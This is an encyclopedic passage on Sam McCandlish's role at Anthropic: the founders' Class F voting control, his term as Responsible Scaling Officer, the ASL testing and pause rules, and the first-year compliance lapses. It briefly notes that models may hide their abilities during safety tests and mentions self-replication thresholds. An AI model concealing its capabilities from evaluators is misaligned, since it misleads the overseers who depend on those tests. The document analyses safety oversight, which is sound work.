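The two executives' areas still depend on each other. Training models and serving customers compete for the same chips, and both reinforcement learning and inference require generating text efficiently. According to TechCrunch's article on the change, Patil and McCandlish both report to Daniela Amodei. Contrary Research and a November 2026 VnExpress article both identify McCandlish as chief architect.

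### The founders' voting share

McCandlish also shares formal control of the company. In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve collective voting control for the seven founders over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company filed its prospectus on October 26, and its stock began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19.

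The founders vote through a holding company, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the Founder LLC. It owns a single share of Class F stock, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no right to dividends or any other economic benefit. Public investors buy Class A stock, which has one vote per share. Class A holders together have at most 49.9% of the vote on these matters, however many shares Anthropic issues.

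A majority of the holding company's members decides how the Class F share votes. Wise noted that any four of the seven founders can therefore control it. McCandlish's vote there counts as much as that of Dario Amodei, the chief executive. If four founders support a proposal and three oppose it, the share's entire 50.1% of the vote goes in favor, enough to pass an ordinary proposal even if every public investor opposes it.

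Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that when the founders have no majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. For example, if one founder had left and the other six were split three to three, a public vote of 60% to 40% would become the overall result.

The arrangement separates control from ownership. Each founder had about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Lichtenberg also reported that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, of which the seven founders together owned about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this stock, which would leave them together with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic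 argued in the prospectus that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Wise objected that public shareholders have to take this on faith, because they cannot change the arrangement by voting.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. The Class F share decides who fills the remaining seats. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them remain. The founders' voting share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have belonged to the holding company for 90 days.

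## Responsible Scaling Officer, 2023 to 2024

For about a year, McCandlish also oversaw Anthropic's main safety commitments. The company adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023, to deal with catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and would not have happened without it. The policy follows an idea that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the testing organization ARC Evals (now METR) were developing at the time.

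### Safety levels, tests and pauses

The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, obviously poses no catastrophic risk. ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model in 2023, at this level. A model reaches ASL-3 if it makes catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already do, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

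Each level required stronger safeguards than the last. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect its systems well enough that criminal groups would be unlikely to steal the model. Before Anthropic could release one, leading experts had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic expected these requirements to start mattering within a year or two. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

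Anthropic had to test for the next level's abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were additional compute. If a new method makes a model as capable as one trained the old way on twice the compute, the model's effective compute doubles. Anthropic planned to track effective compute with measures such as the loss. The policy's section on testing links to the 2020 scaling-laws paper that Kaplan and McCandlish led.

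The tests were meant as an early warning. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, so if models began to trigger a warning at an effective compute of T, they would become dangerous at about 6T. In the worst case, Anthropic would test a model just below T, see no warning, and test it again just below 4T. The warning would then come late, but effective compute could still grow by about 50% before the model became dangerous.

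If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training. It could resume once the safeguards were in place, or once it had shown that the test was too cautious and designed a better one. If a model had already passed the next level, staff had to lock down access to its parameters immediately and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's 2023 statement for the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

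### The officer's duties

The policy made one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for ensuring that Anthropic carried out these commitments properly. The officer had to report to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter, noting any deficiencies, and had to report substantial failures sooner. The listed duties did not include deciding whether to train or release a model, so on paper the officer was mainly a monitor. McCandlish, the first to hold the role, also had authority over training through his technical work.

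Anthropic did not name the officer in the 2023 policy, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*, published when the policy came out, introduces McCandlish only as a co-founder. Business Insider described him in 2024 as both chief technology officer and Responsible Scaling Officer, according to Wikipedia's draft article. The clearest confirmation is Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in October 2024 when he left the post, which says he had held the role "over the last year". He must therefore have started at about the time Anthropic adopted the 2023 policy, but the exact date is not public.

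McCandlish acknowledged the policy's weaknesses in the VentureBeat interview. He said of the division into levels that "there is always some level of arbitrariness in drawing boundaries". Models may also be able to hide their abilities during tests, and he admitted that "we can never be totally sure we are catching everything".

He also acknowledged a conflict of interest. Because Anthropic both releases models and tests them for safety, he said, "there is a temptation to make the tests too easy". He gave this as the reason the board had to approve every change to the policy, even though waiting for approval could slow the company's response to a new danger.

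### The first year and the handover

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after a year and found four lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page.

| Requirement | Lapse | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | The latest tests finished three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Measure autonomy with the tasks listed in the policy | Staff used different tasks without updating the policy | Called the new tasks a stronger test and clarified the rule |
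| Get the best performance out of the model | Some tests left out basic techniques | Began to track such gaps systematically |
| Leave a sixfold buffer before the danger point | Tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer | Relied on observations and rough predictions, and noted this in the new policy |

The company concluded that all four lapses posed "minimal risk", because its models were still well short of the thresholds. That is easy to accept for the three-day delay, which staff used to improve the tests. The other lapses are more serious because they affected what the tests could detect.

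One of the omitted techniques was best-of-N sampling, in which testers let the model try a task many times and keep the best result. A model that completes a task in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Testing only one attempt could therefore make a model look much less dangerous than it would be in the hands of a patient attacker who can recognize a good answer. Anthropic considered a large underestimate unlikely.

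The missing buffer weakened the testing schedule. Testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute gives a timely warning only if the danger point is at more than four times the effective compute of the first warning. Anthropic responded that it did not yet have methods to predict the size of the buffer with confidence, but that abilities were improving smoothly enough for rough predictions to suffice for the time being.

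The change to the autonomy tests bypassed the safeguard that McCandlish had described to VentureBeat. The 2023 policy set the threshold at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks in an appendix. Replacing those tasks arguably changed the policy, and policy changes required the board's approval. Anthropic considered the wording ambiguous and the new tasks a better measure of whether a model can do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. LessWrong commenters on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* debated whether the replacement broke the policy. The new tests may well have been better, but the approval rule was supposed to keep Anthropic from deciding that alone.

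Anthropic concluded from the year that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better way to track its compliance. It announced these conclusions in October 2024, along with the appointment of Kaplan, its chief science officer, as the new Responsible Scaling Officer. It credited McCandlish with overseeing the policy's "initial implementation" and wrote that he would continue to focus on his work as chief technology officer. The announcement does not link his departure from the post to the lapses. Anthropic also advertised a new position, Head of Responsible Scaling, to coordinate the many teams involved, which suggests the work had become too much for an executive with another job.

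### Could the officer be independent?

The main objection to the arrangement is that McCandlish had a stake in the work he was checking. He was a co-founder and led much of the company's technical work, so a pause could have stopped training runs he was responsible for. Kaplan had much the same conflict.

The 2024 update also gave the officer more power. If staff conclude that a model is safely below a threshold, they send their report to the chief executive and the officer for a decision. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that this makes the policy depend on the personal judgment of two people.

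An insider does have some advantages. An executive who runs training knows when the next test is due and can stop a run directly, while an outsider may learn of a problem too late. Nicholas Joseph, who had led the pretraining of Anthropic's early models with McCandlish, argued in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the policy can also give a company a commercial reason to work on safety. Once a model reaches ASL-3, the company cannot earn money from it until the safeguards work, so the safety teams come under the same pressure to deliver as the product teams. But this rule gives the company a financial reason not to conclude that a model has reached ASL-3, which is the temptation McCandlish described.

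Anthropic's answer to the objection relies on its board, the Trust and its staff. The first five trustees included the heads of the RAND Corporation and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, according to the 2023 forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees served one-year terms and elected their own successors, so the executives could not simply replace them. Christiano, who had inspired the policy, was also a trustee, which gave the Trust expertise but made it less independent of the policy.

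These checks were limited in McCandlish's time. The board and the Trust received the test results, but they relied on the officer's own reports to learn whether the company was following the policy. The board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy but did not need its consent. Employees could have provided independent information, but under the 2023 policy Anthropic would set up an anonymous channel for reporting violations only as part of reaching ASL-3. Its models were all still at ASL-2 when McCandlish left the post, although by then the company had an internal process for reporting safety issues.

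Later versions of the policy closed some of these gaps. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, employees can report violations to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member also receives it. An outside party reviews the company's compliance about once a year. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's reports assessing its models' risks, and it must approve the reviewers.

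These changes make it harder to hide a missed deadline or a skipped test, but they do less to ensure sound judgment about whether a model is dangerous. The annual review covers only procedure, and the chief executive and the officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust must approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, argued that outside auditors and the law will eventually have to take over such policies from the companies.

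McCandlish never had to enforce a pause that would have delayed his own work, because Anthropic's models fell well short of ASL-3 in the company's tests. His year in the post is therefore weak evidence about whether he would have enforced one.

### The policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Version 3.4, in effect since July, sets out safety recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. The officer's post remains, and its duties now include approving decisions to develop or release models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed on November 10 that,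 based on the models it expects to build, it had met the policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.
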